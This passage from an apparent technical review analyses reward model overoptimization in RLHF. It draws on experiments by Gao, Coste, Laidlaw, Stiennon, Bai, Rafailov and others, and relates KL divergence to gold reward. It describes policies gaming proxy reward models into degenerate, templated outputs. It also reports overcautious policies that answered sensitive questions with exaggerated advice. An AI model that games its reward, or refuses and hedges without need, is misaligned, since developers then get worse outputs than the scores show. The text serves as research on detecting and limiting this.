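This is weaker support for quadratic growth than it may seem, because a straight line would also explain 96% of the variation in a quantity that grew with the square root of the number of steps. If log-probabilities shifted at that rate, KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The KL measurements by Gao and colleagues are more direct evidence, but they come from a single setup.

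Wang and colleagues also extended the straight line by extrapolating the change in weights over the first 300 steps, without further training. Accuracy on a mathematics competition improved until the equivalent of about step 900, then fell. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which grow as the line gets longer. This threefold increase in distance is slightly larger than the increase that takes the fitted curve from its peak to zero, but the experiment measured accuracy, not gold reward under a learned reward model.

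The factor of 2.7 also requires steps of constant size, but many runs reduce the learning rate as they go, which makes later steps smaller. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero and d grows in proportion to it at each step, a run reaches the zero only if it passes the peak within about the first 20% of its steps, compared with the first 37% at a constant rate.

KL must also keep growing to reach the predicted peak. Gao and colleagues saw it level off under stronger KL penalties. It can also level off without a penalty, because training has less to reinforce once most responses to a prompt receive similar rewards. It must level off as the policy nears the maximum set by surprisal. The 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps, although gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. A larger policy may therefore need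 more steps to reach the peak.

PPO slows the growth of KL by limiting each update. It compares the new policy with a recent version and typically stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase exceeds 20%. Gao and colleagues say that in a well-tuned implementation, this limit makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. The effect depends on the size of the updates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with noisy verifiable rewards, leaves the limit out because it is only a second-order correction in that analysis.

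However, the policy used for comparison is updated during training, so the allowed changes compound. A token with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 can reach 90% after 50 increases of 20%. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that the KL of each policy-gradient update is bounded even without a KL penalty, but these updates can also add up. If each of 1,000 updates moves the policy by 0.0001 nats in the same direction, each adds 0.01 to d (the square root of KL), for a total d of 10 and a KL of 100 nats. If the updates went in unrelated directions, the total KL would be only 0.1 nats.

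## Experiments with a known gold reward

When a reward model supplies the gold reward, researchers can score a policy at every KL it reaches and check whether gold reward peaks and falls as the fitted curves predict. Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments of this kind. Other groups have since repeated them with open models, and some of those runs ended with gold reward far below that of the initial policy.

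### Setup and scoring

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and training method. Every policy and reward model came from the GPT-3 family, and the gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90% of the pairs and held out the rest to check how well each proxy had learned.

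These labels contain no random disagreement, whereas human labelers often contradict one another. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. Their trends exclude two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance and didn't fit the trends. For reinforcement learning they used PPO with no KL penalty and mostly default settings, and they warn that other settings might produce different trends.

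The researchers estimate the best-of-n score for every n from a single set of N responses per prompt. They rank the responses by proxy score and calculate how likely each is to rank highest among n responses drawn at random from the set. With three responses and n = 2, the top response wins in two of the three possible draws, the middle one wins in the third, and the worst never wins. The estimate is the average gold score weighted by these probabilities. When n = N, only one draw is possible, so the estimate for each prompt is noisiest at the highest KL.

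The curves describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. One of the paper's examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12-million-parameter proxy was used to pick the best of 10 responses, the top answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy score rose with each new answer, while the gold score fell and then rose. The gold score is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since it was higher for the pothole than for the sponge.

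### The measured peaks

Gold reward rose and then fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues show this in plots but don't list the KL at which each proxy's curve peaked or each run ended. The point where the fitted gold reward curve falls back to zero is an extrapolation for any reinforcement learning run that ended before KL reached about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, it is an extrapolation unless gold reward peaked at a KL of 2.5 nats or less.

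"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports weak evidence for the hypothesis that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a much higher score.

In runs against a 12-million-parameter proxy, a larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's, and a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both policies. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy faster.

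If two policies peak at the same KL, the fitted equation also predicts that their gold reward will fall to zero at the same KL. On this evidence, a larger policy is no closer to collapse than a smaller one at a given KL.

### Testing the curves beyond the data

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation using data up to about 6 nats, before they had data up to 10 nats. The equation predicted the later data well, but this extended the range by a factor of only 1.7 in KL, or 1.3 in d.

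This test covers more of the decline for some proxies than for others. If gold reward peaks at 6 nats, the curve still predicts 91% of the peak gain at 10 nats, so the test barely reaches the decline. If it peaks at 3 nats, the test is much harder, because the predicted share falls from 84% at the end of the original data to 32% at 10 nats. If the equation also held for another factor of 1.7, to 17 nats, the tested range would include the point where the predicted gain returns to zero for any proxy whose gold reward peaks below about 4 nats. For better proxies, that point would still be beyond the tested range.

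The reinforcement learning test is weaker. The researchers fitted α and β to the low-KL part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the rest of the run. This checks whether coefficients from early in a run still fit later, but it isn't an independent check of the equation. The researchers had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the equation, and they rejected one alternative partly because it extrapolated poorly.

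The choice of equation matters a lot at high KL. The rejected alternative replaces log d with log(1 + d), which gives the curve a finite slope at the start. Suppose the original equation has α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, and the alternative's coefficients are chosen so that the two curves agree at 1 nat and at 9 nats. At 55 nats the original predicts a gold reward of 0.74 and the alternative predicts 0.54. The curves reach zero at 403 and 151 nats, respectively. These two curves can be distinguished by runs that go well past 9 nats, but a third equation could match the original throughout the measured range and still cross zero somewhere else. The test therefore supports the reinforcement learning curve only over the range the runs covered, and doesn't confirm a zero predicted beyond it.

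Another reason for caution is that Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory equation for the proxy scores, and the ones they tried consistently underestimated the scores at high KL. They also say their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect that the curves may not hold for models that are.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

At the same KL, reinforcement learning has gained less gold reward than best-of-n and lost less to overoptimization. The two methods look much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL. Reinforcement learning initially needs a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward, despite using more KL. A reinforcement learning run at 30 nats may therefore be improving on every measure, even though best-of-n against the same proxy would have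 collapsed long before 30 nats if it could get there.

The horizontal axis could also be the entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of their variety, instead of KL. In the discussion under Leo Gao's (username leogao) post announcing the paper, the researchers said that entropy typically falls roughly linearly during training. They expected a plot against entropy to look similar but noisier, with a worse fit.

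### The KL penalty and early stopping

In the penalty experiments, a run with a penalty had the same gold reward at a given KL as a run without one, but a higher proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. The difference in proxy reward also means that the two runs had learned different policies, even though their KL and gold reward matched.

Asked about this under leogao's post, the researchers guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps have some odd effect. They had seen the match between penalty and early stopping in other environments, but not with some other hyperparameters. They said they were less confident in that result than in the paper's others.

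Later work suggests that gold reward can depend on how a run reaches a given KL. *Scaling Up RL* recommended resetting the reference policy partway through a run, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with a weaker penalty. In theory the two should be equivalent. The best policy under a penalty λ gives each response y a probability proportional to

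π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where r is the proxy reward. If developers make this policy the new reference and train to the optimum again, the exponent becomes 2r(y)/λ, exactly as if they had used λ/2 from the start.

In practice, the resets did better than a weaker penalty. The researchers attribute this to resets keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model has already worked well. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize, allowing more steps between resets also gave a better tradeoff between KL and gold reward. A fitted curve may therefore apply only to one training procedure, and gold reward could peak later under another procedure with the same reward model.

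### A replication with open models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They reversed 25% of the labels in some experiments because human labelers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

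Their best-of-n runs went up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring these samples for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. Even at 8.4 nats, they found it hard to see a decline in gold reward with accurate labels, but the decline was clear when 25% of the labels were reversed. Noisy labels make the proxy worse, so gold reward peaks at a lower KL, which best-of-n can reach.

Most of their PPO runs stayed below a KL of 150, and they cut the plots off there because the decline was already visible. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. Coste and colleagues estimated KL as the average of

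½ × (log π(y)/π₀(y))²,

which never goes negative and varies less from sample to sample than the plain log-ratio. It is accurate when the log-ratio is small, so it works well if software applies it to each token and adds up the results. For a whole response at high KL it is far too large. A value of 150 would then mean a typical log-ratio of √300, so the true KL could be no more than about 17 nats. Their formula doesn't specify which of these they did, so 150 could be close to the true KL or at least nine times too high.

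A policy trained against a single reward model gave long, repetitive answers. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, it named the correct airport and then repeated several times that it was a major hub and a popular destination. The software limited answers to 256 tokens, which limited how long and repetitive they could get.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed, then scored responses with either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a term for disagreement. With best-of-n, neither rule showed overoptimization up to 8.4 nats. With PPO, both needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which prevented the decline in gold reward but also greatly reduced the gain. This result fits the early-stopping account, since a penalty that strong could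 stop a run before its peak. In a longer test of 10,000 steps, the policies trained with the two rules stayed close to their best gold reward.

The five reward models also behaved differently from one another. In the best-of-n runs, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This goes against the suggestion that held-out loss determines how well a reward model withstands optimization. Because the random seed matters too, a developer can't locate the peak precisely from the reward model's size and the amount of data alone.

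### Runs that ended below the initial policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as true reward falling below that of the initial policy, which also defines the collapse region. To test for it, they used Coste and colleagues' initial policy and training code, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The initial policy's gold reward was 16.37. The table gives the median result of five seeds at each KL penalty.

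| Penalty λ | Gold reward after training | Change from initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.16 | −7.21 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | −7.53 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 | −2.15 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | −3.64 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 | +0.44 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | +0.15 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 | −0.12 |

This is clear evidence that ordinary PPO can push gold reward far below its starting point. Without a penalty, the loss was about 16 times the best gain that any KL penalty achieved. Laidlaw and colleagues list these results by λ, not by KL, but the fitted equation gives a rough estimate of the KL. It predicts a loss of 16 times the peak gain at about 130 times the peak KL. With a peak at 10 nats, that would be 1,300 nats, or about 5 nats per token if they kept the 256-token limit. A policy that far from its starting point would probably write nonsense. The KL estimate would be lower if the unpenalized run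 had passed through a higher peak than the penalized runs reached.

The collapse also looks more abrupt than the equation predicts. If proxy reward rises in proportion to d and each run reaches its optimum, lowering λ from 0.025 to 0.008 multiplies KL by about 10. The equation predicts that an increase of that size from the peak would leave gold reward about 0.2 points below the initial policy's, but the measured loss was 3.64 points. Results at λ = 0.008 also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.75. Some seeds may have collapsed while others didn't, in which case a smooth curve through their average would describe none of them well.

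Wolf and colleagues' first-round gold scores turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. They also used proxy reward models much smaller than the policy, which makes an early peak more likely.

### Runs that stayed above it

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a stronger setup. They trained their proxy reward models on about 278,000 comparisons labeled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Most of the proxies were the same size as the policy. They kept a KL penalty throughout, usually with λ = 0.05.

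Performance under standard reinforcement learning leveled off in these runs but didn't collapse. The table shows how often the gold model rated each model's response above the dataset's reference response.

| Policy and task | Initial policy | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% |
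| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% |

Only two methods, both of which train directly on preference pairs, produced results below the initial policy. On the chat task, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fell from 12.5% to 12.4% with one method and to 10.9% with the other, which are small differences for a single seed.

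The penalty seems to have caused much of the leveling off. In a separate test with one seed, standard PPO reached 59.6%, and moving the reference policy forward during training, with the same reward model, raised this to 67.5%. Lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.03 also improved the gold score. These gains suggest that the original runs had not passed their peak, since allowing them to move further should then have made them worse.

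Their full method also retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, with more weight on responses that the current policy is likely to give. This raised the result to 71.7% after three rounds and 74.9% after five. Their plots for this method extend to about 80 nats from the initial policy. The reweighting was very mild, since they raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become e⁵⁰ times more likely would gain only 5% in weight. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a fresh reward model, but they didn't test this separately in their ablations.

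These experiments show that a policy can still be improving 80 nats from its starting point if developers update the reward model and the reference policy during training. OpenAI's estimate of a peak at around 10 nats was for settings such as summarization, so the peak for one reward model is a poor guide to the peak for another.

Ackermann and colleagues also built a toy problem in which the true reward is a known formula and each action is a point on a plane. The reward model was accurate where the initial policy chose its points, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved away. True reward rose and then fell, which supports the view that responses outside the reward model's training range cause the downturn. They also prove that unlimited data from the initial policy may not fix the problem if the reward model is too simple to match the true preferences everywhere.

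### Best-of-n with newer models

Two recent papers on improving reward models include best-of-n tests with modern policies. *APLOT* (2025) used a 27-billion-parameter gold model and 300 prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. When several standard reward models selected responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy, gold reward leveled off or fell beyond 2 nats, a distance reached with only about 19 samples. If the peak is at 2 nats, the best-of-n equation predicts that gold reward will return to zero at 8 nats, or about 8,000 samples, which is within the range that Coste and colleagues covered. With the paper's own reward model, gold reward kept rising throughout the tested range.

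*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts, at KL divergences of up to 5 nats, or 405 samples. The standard model gave its chosen responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses had the lowest gold scores. A steep rise in proxy reward can therefore be a sign of a worse reward model, so a developer who sees only the proxy could easily pick the wrong one.

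### When the gold model is wrong

A policy can exploit even a larger gold model, so using one doesn't remove the basic weakness of these experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues considered training a policy directly on the gold model to see how well it could do, but found that the policy could exploit that model with enough optimization.

Their best KL-penalized runs may include a failure that the gold reward didn't detect. They also used GPT-4o mini to compare the trained policies with the initial one. At λ = 0.025, it preferred the trained policy 51.5% of the time for the median seed but only 12% of the time for the worst seed, which they classify as reward hacking. Yet the standard deviation of gold reward across the five seeds was only 0.27, so the worst seed's gold reward can't have been much below the initial policy's, even though the run had collapsed by GPT-4o mini's preferences.

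## Preference-trained models judged by people or by another model

Human judgments are expensive, so runs that rely on them usually have quality measurements at only a few KLs, too few to fit a curve. Even one measurement limits what α/β can be, because the reinforcement learning equation is positive only while log d is less than α/β. If people still prefer a model to its initial policy at K nats, then

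α/β > ½ log K.

If quality is still rising at K nats, α/β must be greater than 1 + ½ log K.

For example, a model that beats its initial policy at 18 nats only shows that α/β is above 1.4. A model that is worse than its initial policy at 250 nats shows that α/β is below 2.8, which puts the peak below 34 nats. These limits assume the equation holds, and they apply only to the setup they came from, because α and β change with the reward model, its training data and the training method.

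### Summaries from 2 to 250 nats

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues listed the KL of six policies that they had trained with PPO to summarize Reddit posts.

| Policy parameters | Reward model | λ | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | First version | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 billion | Third version | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3 billion | Third version | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3 billion | Third version | 0.05 | 19.0 |
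| 1.3 billion | Final version | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| 6.7 billion | Final version | 0.05 | 14.0 |

The three runs against the third reward model started from the same policy, so we can use them to check the formula for the best KL under a penalty, (c/2λ)², where c is the slope of proxy reward in d. Solving for c gives 0.39, 0.43 and 0.44. The slope is nearly constant, as the formula assumes, although halving λ multiplied KL by 5 instead of the predicted 4. If the slope had stayed at 0.44, a λ of about 0.014 would have taken the policy to 250 nats.

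The last two policies in the table were the final models. Labelers preferred the smaller one's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, and the larger one's about 70% of the time. For a supervised model ten times the size of the smaller policy, the figure was only 43%. Both final models were therefore well above their initial policies at 14 to 18 nats. However, labelers saw summaries written at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. KL normally describes ordinary sampling, so the judged summaries may have been further from the initial policy than the table shows.

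The reward model was also still useful at that distance. On pairs of summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, it agreed with labelers 62% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 60%. On pairs from the supervised model of the same size, both rates were about 70%. The drop in agreement therefore seems to come from the pairs being harder to tell apart rather than from the policy leaving the range where the reward model works.

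Stiennon and colleagues' data collection probably helped. The final reward model's training set included 8,293 comparisons between two summaries from the same PPO policy, at either 9.4 or 19.0 nats from the initial policy. Its training data therefore already included summaries about as far from the initial policy as those the final models produced. A reward model trained only on the initial policy's summaries might have failed sooner.

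Labelers compared the reference summaries with summaries from policies trained against the third reward model under a range of KL penalties. The policies' summaries improved under light optimization and got worse under heavier optimization. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so people tended to like the higher-scoring summaries less.

The paper includes samples from a policy at 250 nats. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A complaint about negative effects on his fitness follows, and the summary ends with a profane demand for change and the word "pls". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a saved password follow nearly the same template, with the same misspellings, but still convey the gist of each post.

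At the 48-token limit, 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token. On average, the trained policy made each token it wrote about 180 times as likely as the initial policy did. The initial policy must therefore have typically given these tokens a probability below 1 in 180, since no probability exceeds 1. Over a whole summary, restricting the initial policy to a set of responses it would produce about once in 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ tries would give the same divergence. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, at 14 nats, made its tokens only about 1.3 times as likely as the initial policy did.

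Later tests of the reward models suggest where part of the template came from. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary above the original 66% of the time, so a closing plea for help could raise the score even when it made no sense. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 25% of the time. However, the larger model did worse on repetition, scoring a post's title repeated twice above the title alone 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

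The policy at 250 nats was almost certainly worse than the initial policy, which wrote normal English. If so, α/β for this reward model was below 2.8. The next table shows the equation's predicted gain at the KLs discussed here, as a share of the gain at the peak. The columns are the three peaks calculated earlier for illustrative ratios, plus OpenAI's estimate of about 10 nats for settings such as summarization.

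| KL (nats) | Peak at 10 nats | Peak at 20 nats | Peak at 55 nats | Peak at 148 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 98% | 99% | 85% | 67% |
| 18 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 72% |
| 100 | −48% | 44% | 94% | 98% |
| 250 | −305% | −92% | 51% | 96% |

The final models' success at 14 and 18 nats fits every column, but the failure at 250 nats fits only the first two. This failure is the clearest case in which human readers could see a policy in the collapse region, but that policy had 14 times the KL of the final model of the same size.

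Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats of KL. They tried three learned reward models and ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. When best-of-n and PPO had reached the same average proxy reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally, even though PPO had reached a higher KL. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern with a gold model in place of people.

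### Dialogue runs below 100 nats

Two years later, Bai and colleagues trained dialogue assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. KL typically stayed below 100 nats even though they penalized it very weakly. They limited responses to 128 tokens in most runs, so 100 nats would be at least 0.8 nats per token. They also cut some runs short when training became unstable, particularly with smaller models, so the KLs they reached partly depend on when they stopped.

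In "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", Bai et al. (2022) tested for overoptimization by splitting their comparison data in half and training a separate reward model (a "preference model") on each half. They trained policies against one preference model and scored them with both. The scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. The gap was smaller with larger preference models.

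The held-out score can keep rising more slowly than the training score, so a gap between them doesn't mean that quality fell. The gap could also understate the problem, since the two preference models had the same design and similar data and may share mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake would score well on both. When Bai and colleagues trained smaller policies against equally small preference models, the results eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter preference model.

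In a more direct test, crowdworkers held conversations in which two snapshots from the same run each proposed a response, and they chose the better one at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They measured the scores from the initial snapshot, so zero represents the initial policy's quality, as it does in the fitted curves. The scores improved significantly during training, but by less than the preference model had predicted.

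Part of the shortfall came from a difference between the training and evaluation conversations, not from overoptimization. During training, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the snapshots. When the preference model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to their choices. The remaining gap could come from the preference model's errors or from reducing pairwise choices to a single scale.

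If these runs reached 100 nats and still beat the initial policy, α/β was above 2.3 and the peak was above 13.5 nats. That would rule out a 10-nat peak for this setup, but not a 20-nat one. If quality was still rising at 100 nats, the peak was above 100 nats.

A single policy can be past the peak on some prompts and still short of it on others. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn and scores highly on harmlessness, so further optimization for harmlessness had stopped improving the policy while its helpful answers could still get better. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.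 An average over all prompts can hide such a decline, and changing the mix of prompts may move the peak.

They also compared two 52-billion-parameter runs with equal amounts of preference data. One preference model learned only from about 44,000 original comparisons. The other learned from an equal mixture of original comparisons, comparisons of best-of-n responses, and comparisons of responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This supports the idea that a reward model is more useful when its training data covers the responses a policy will later produce, even without extra data.

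### Whether these runs were small changes

Bai and colleagues took the nearly linear relationship between reward and d to suggest that, for most of RLHF training, the policy stays close enough to the initial policy for their expansion around it to be accurate. A straight line has no peak, so if gold reward were also nearly linear in d, most of training would be far from any peak.

Their own two-model test suggests that the regime ends partway through training. While changes are small and continue in the same direction, each preference model's score should rise in proportion to d, with its own slope. Two scores that match at the start have equal slopes, so they should keep matching. But they separated after 150,000 samples, so by then either the change was no longer small or the policy had turned in a direction that only the training preference model rewarded. The explanation could still hold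 for the earlier part of each run.

The KLs are also large for a first-order expansion, which assumes a small change. In the yes/no model, turning an even choice into a certainty takes 0.693 nats. A run at 100 nats with 128-token responses averages slightly more than that per token, about 0.78 nats. At 10 nats the average is 0.08 nats per token, comparable to shifting an even choice to 70/30, so the expansion is more plausible there.

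A straight line can also appear when changes are large. Suppose that proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the initial policy. The best policy under a penalty λ multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. This moves the average score up by σ²/λ, at a KL of σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

gain in proxy reward = σ√(2 × KL),

which is linear in d at any KL. A straight line in proxy reward therefore gives little reason to think that a run is still far from its gold peak.

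### Training directly on preference pairs

Many developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known way of doing so, usually called DPO. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the usual loss for training a reward model and train the policy itself to predict which response people preferred. The policy doesn't need to generate any text during training.

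The paper compared methods on a task where the true reward was known, writing text with positive sentiment. Across 22 runs, the researchers measured true reward and KL per response every 100 steps. PPO's target KLs were 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, all below the three peaks in the earlier table of illustrative ratios. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward, which is another reason not to assume that one method's peak applies to another.

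Rafailov and colleagues looked for overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of λ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the allowed KL increased. They saw the same pattern in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue data.

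When λ allowed a large KL, the win rate was highest after only 25% of the data, then fell as KL continued to grow. At 128 pairs per step, that is about 180 steps, only 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up. The true peak could have come even earlier, because each run was tested at only a few checkpoints. A single pass through the data, which many developers would consider cautious, went well past the peak.

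Smaller models overoptimized sooner. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones and showed signs of decline almost immediately. In direct methods the policy also takes the place of the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues found to delay the peak. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict their other finding, that policy size barely affects the peak.

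The loss function mattered too. All three methods work with the quantity

x = λ × (log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response),

where a log-ratio is log(π(y)/π₀(y)). DPO's loss always falls as x grows, so it keeps pushing the two responses apart, though ever more weakly. IPO aims for x = 1 and pushes back if x goes higher. SLiC stops pushing at x = 1 but doesn't push back. IPO generally ended at lower KLs for the same λ, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization. SLiC behaved much like DPO, so pushing back seems to matter more than merely stopping.

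None of these losses measures KL on the policy's own responses. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a policy can fit the preference pairs while moving probability to responses outside them. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses often fall during training, so other responses must become more likely. In these methods, λ limits KL less strongly than an explicit penalty does in reinforcement learning.

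Rafailov and colleagues plot KL without listing its value at each peak, so their results can't be placed precisely among the predicted peaks. They also put win rates directly in place of gold reward, so the zeros of their fitted curves need careful interpretation. The equation equals zero when d is zero, but the initial policy wins some comparisons against human-written summaries. Unless its win rate is subtracted first, a zero on the curve represents a model that never wins rather than one that is as good as the initial policy. The α and β terms of an uncorrected curve must also account for that starting win rate, which could shift the fitted peak.

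Training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. A DPO or SLiC model's loss and its accuracy at predicting held-out preferences both had almost no relationship to its win rate. Correcting for response length changed the tradeoff between KL and win rate but didn't remove overoptimization. Developers using these methods may need to judge responses from several checkpoints to know whether training has passed the peak.

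### Later comparisons of KL and reward

Some published KL values are too ambiguous to compare with the fitted curves. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that RLHF significantly improved responses at almost zero KL from the original policy. The paper describes a per-token penalty, so the figure may also be per token, in which case the KL per response could be much larger.

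*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares training methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using prompts from Bai and colleagues' dialogue data. DPO had the lowest KL, at 0.079. If that is per response, the model has barely moved, about as much as if it had discarded 8% of its original responses. If it is per token, a 200-token response would be at about 16 nats, close to the peak for an α/β of 2.5. The paper also scores the online methods with the reward model they trained against, so the comparison can't show whether gold reward had peaked.

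Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, measured KL and reward for 1-billion-parameter Pythia models trained on summaries and dialogue. They compared PPO with their own algorithm, KLQ, over a range of KL penalties. Proxy reward didn't rise steadily with KL for either algorithm, and they attribute this mostly to noise between runs. A dip in a reward curve with one run per penalty is therefore weak evidence of a peak. Their runs also lasted only 75,000 episodes, compared with a million for the final summarizers in 2020.

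The two algorithms reached similar rewards at similar KLs, yet GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty tested. Each setting used only 32 prompts, each judged in both orders, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. If the advantage is real, two policies can match in both KL and proxy reward and still differ in quality, which a curve that depends on KL alone would not show.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies online training that rewards varied output instead of penalizing KL from a reference policy. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained stably and improved on its initial policy at a low learning rate. Standard training with a KL penalty remained stable at a learning rate ten times higher.

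Without the KL penalty, KL grew roughly in proportion to training time for the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, and neither collapsed immediately. Gao and colleagues saw faster, quadratic growth, so these models would take longer to get from the KL where predicted gold reward peaks to the KL where it falls to zero.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KLs similar to those that were safe for both the smaller and the larger model. Its KL drifted upward until quality fell, even with PPO's limit on each update tightened to 0.01% from the usual 20%.

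## KL in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model to work through mathematics, coding or science problems before it answers. Its responses can be thousands of tokens long. The reward usually comes from a check rather than a learned reward model, and the KL penalty is weak or absent.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known run of this kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and on whether the response followed the required format. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 late in the run. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for American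 high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale runs, but it did use a KL penalty, with a coefficient λ of 0.001. How much this penalty restrains a policy depends on whether the software sums KL over a response or averages it across tokens. At 0.1 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, penalizing the sum would subtract 1 point, the typical reward for a correct answer, while penalizing the average would subtract 0.0001 points. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARMOR* that reasoning recipes often put the penalty in the training loss rather than the reward to avoid punishing long responses.

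### Removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a widely reused open training recipe, omits the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from the initial model. The recipe's reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

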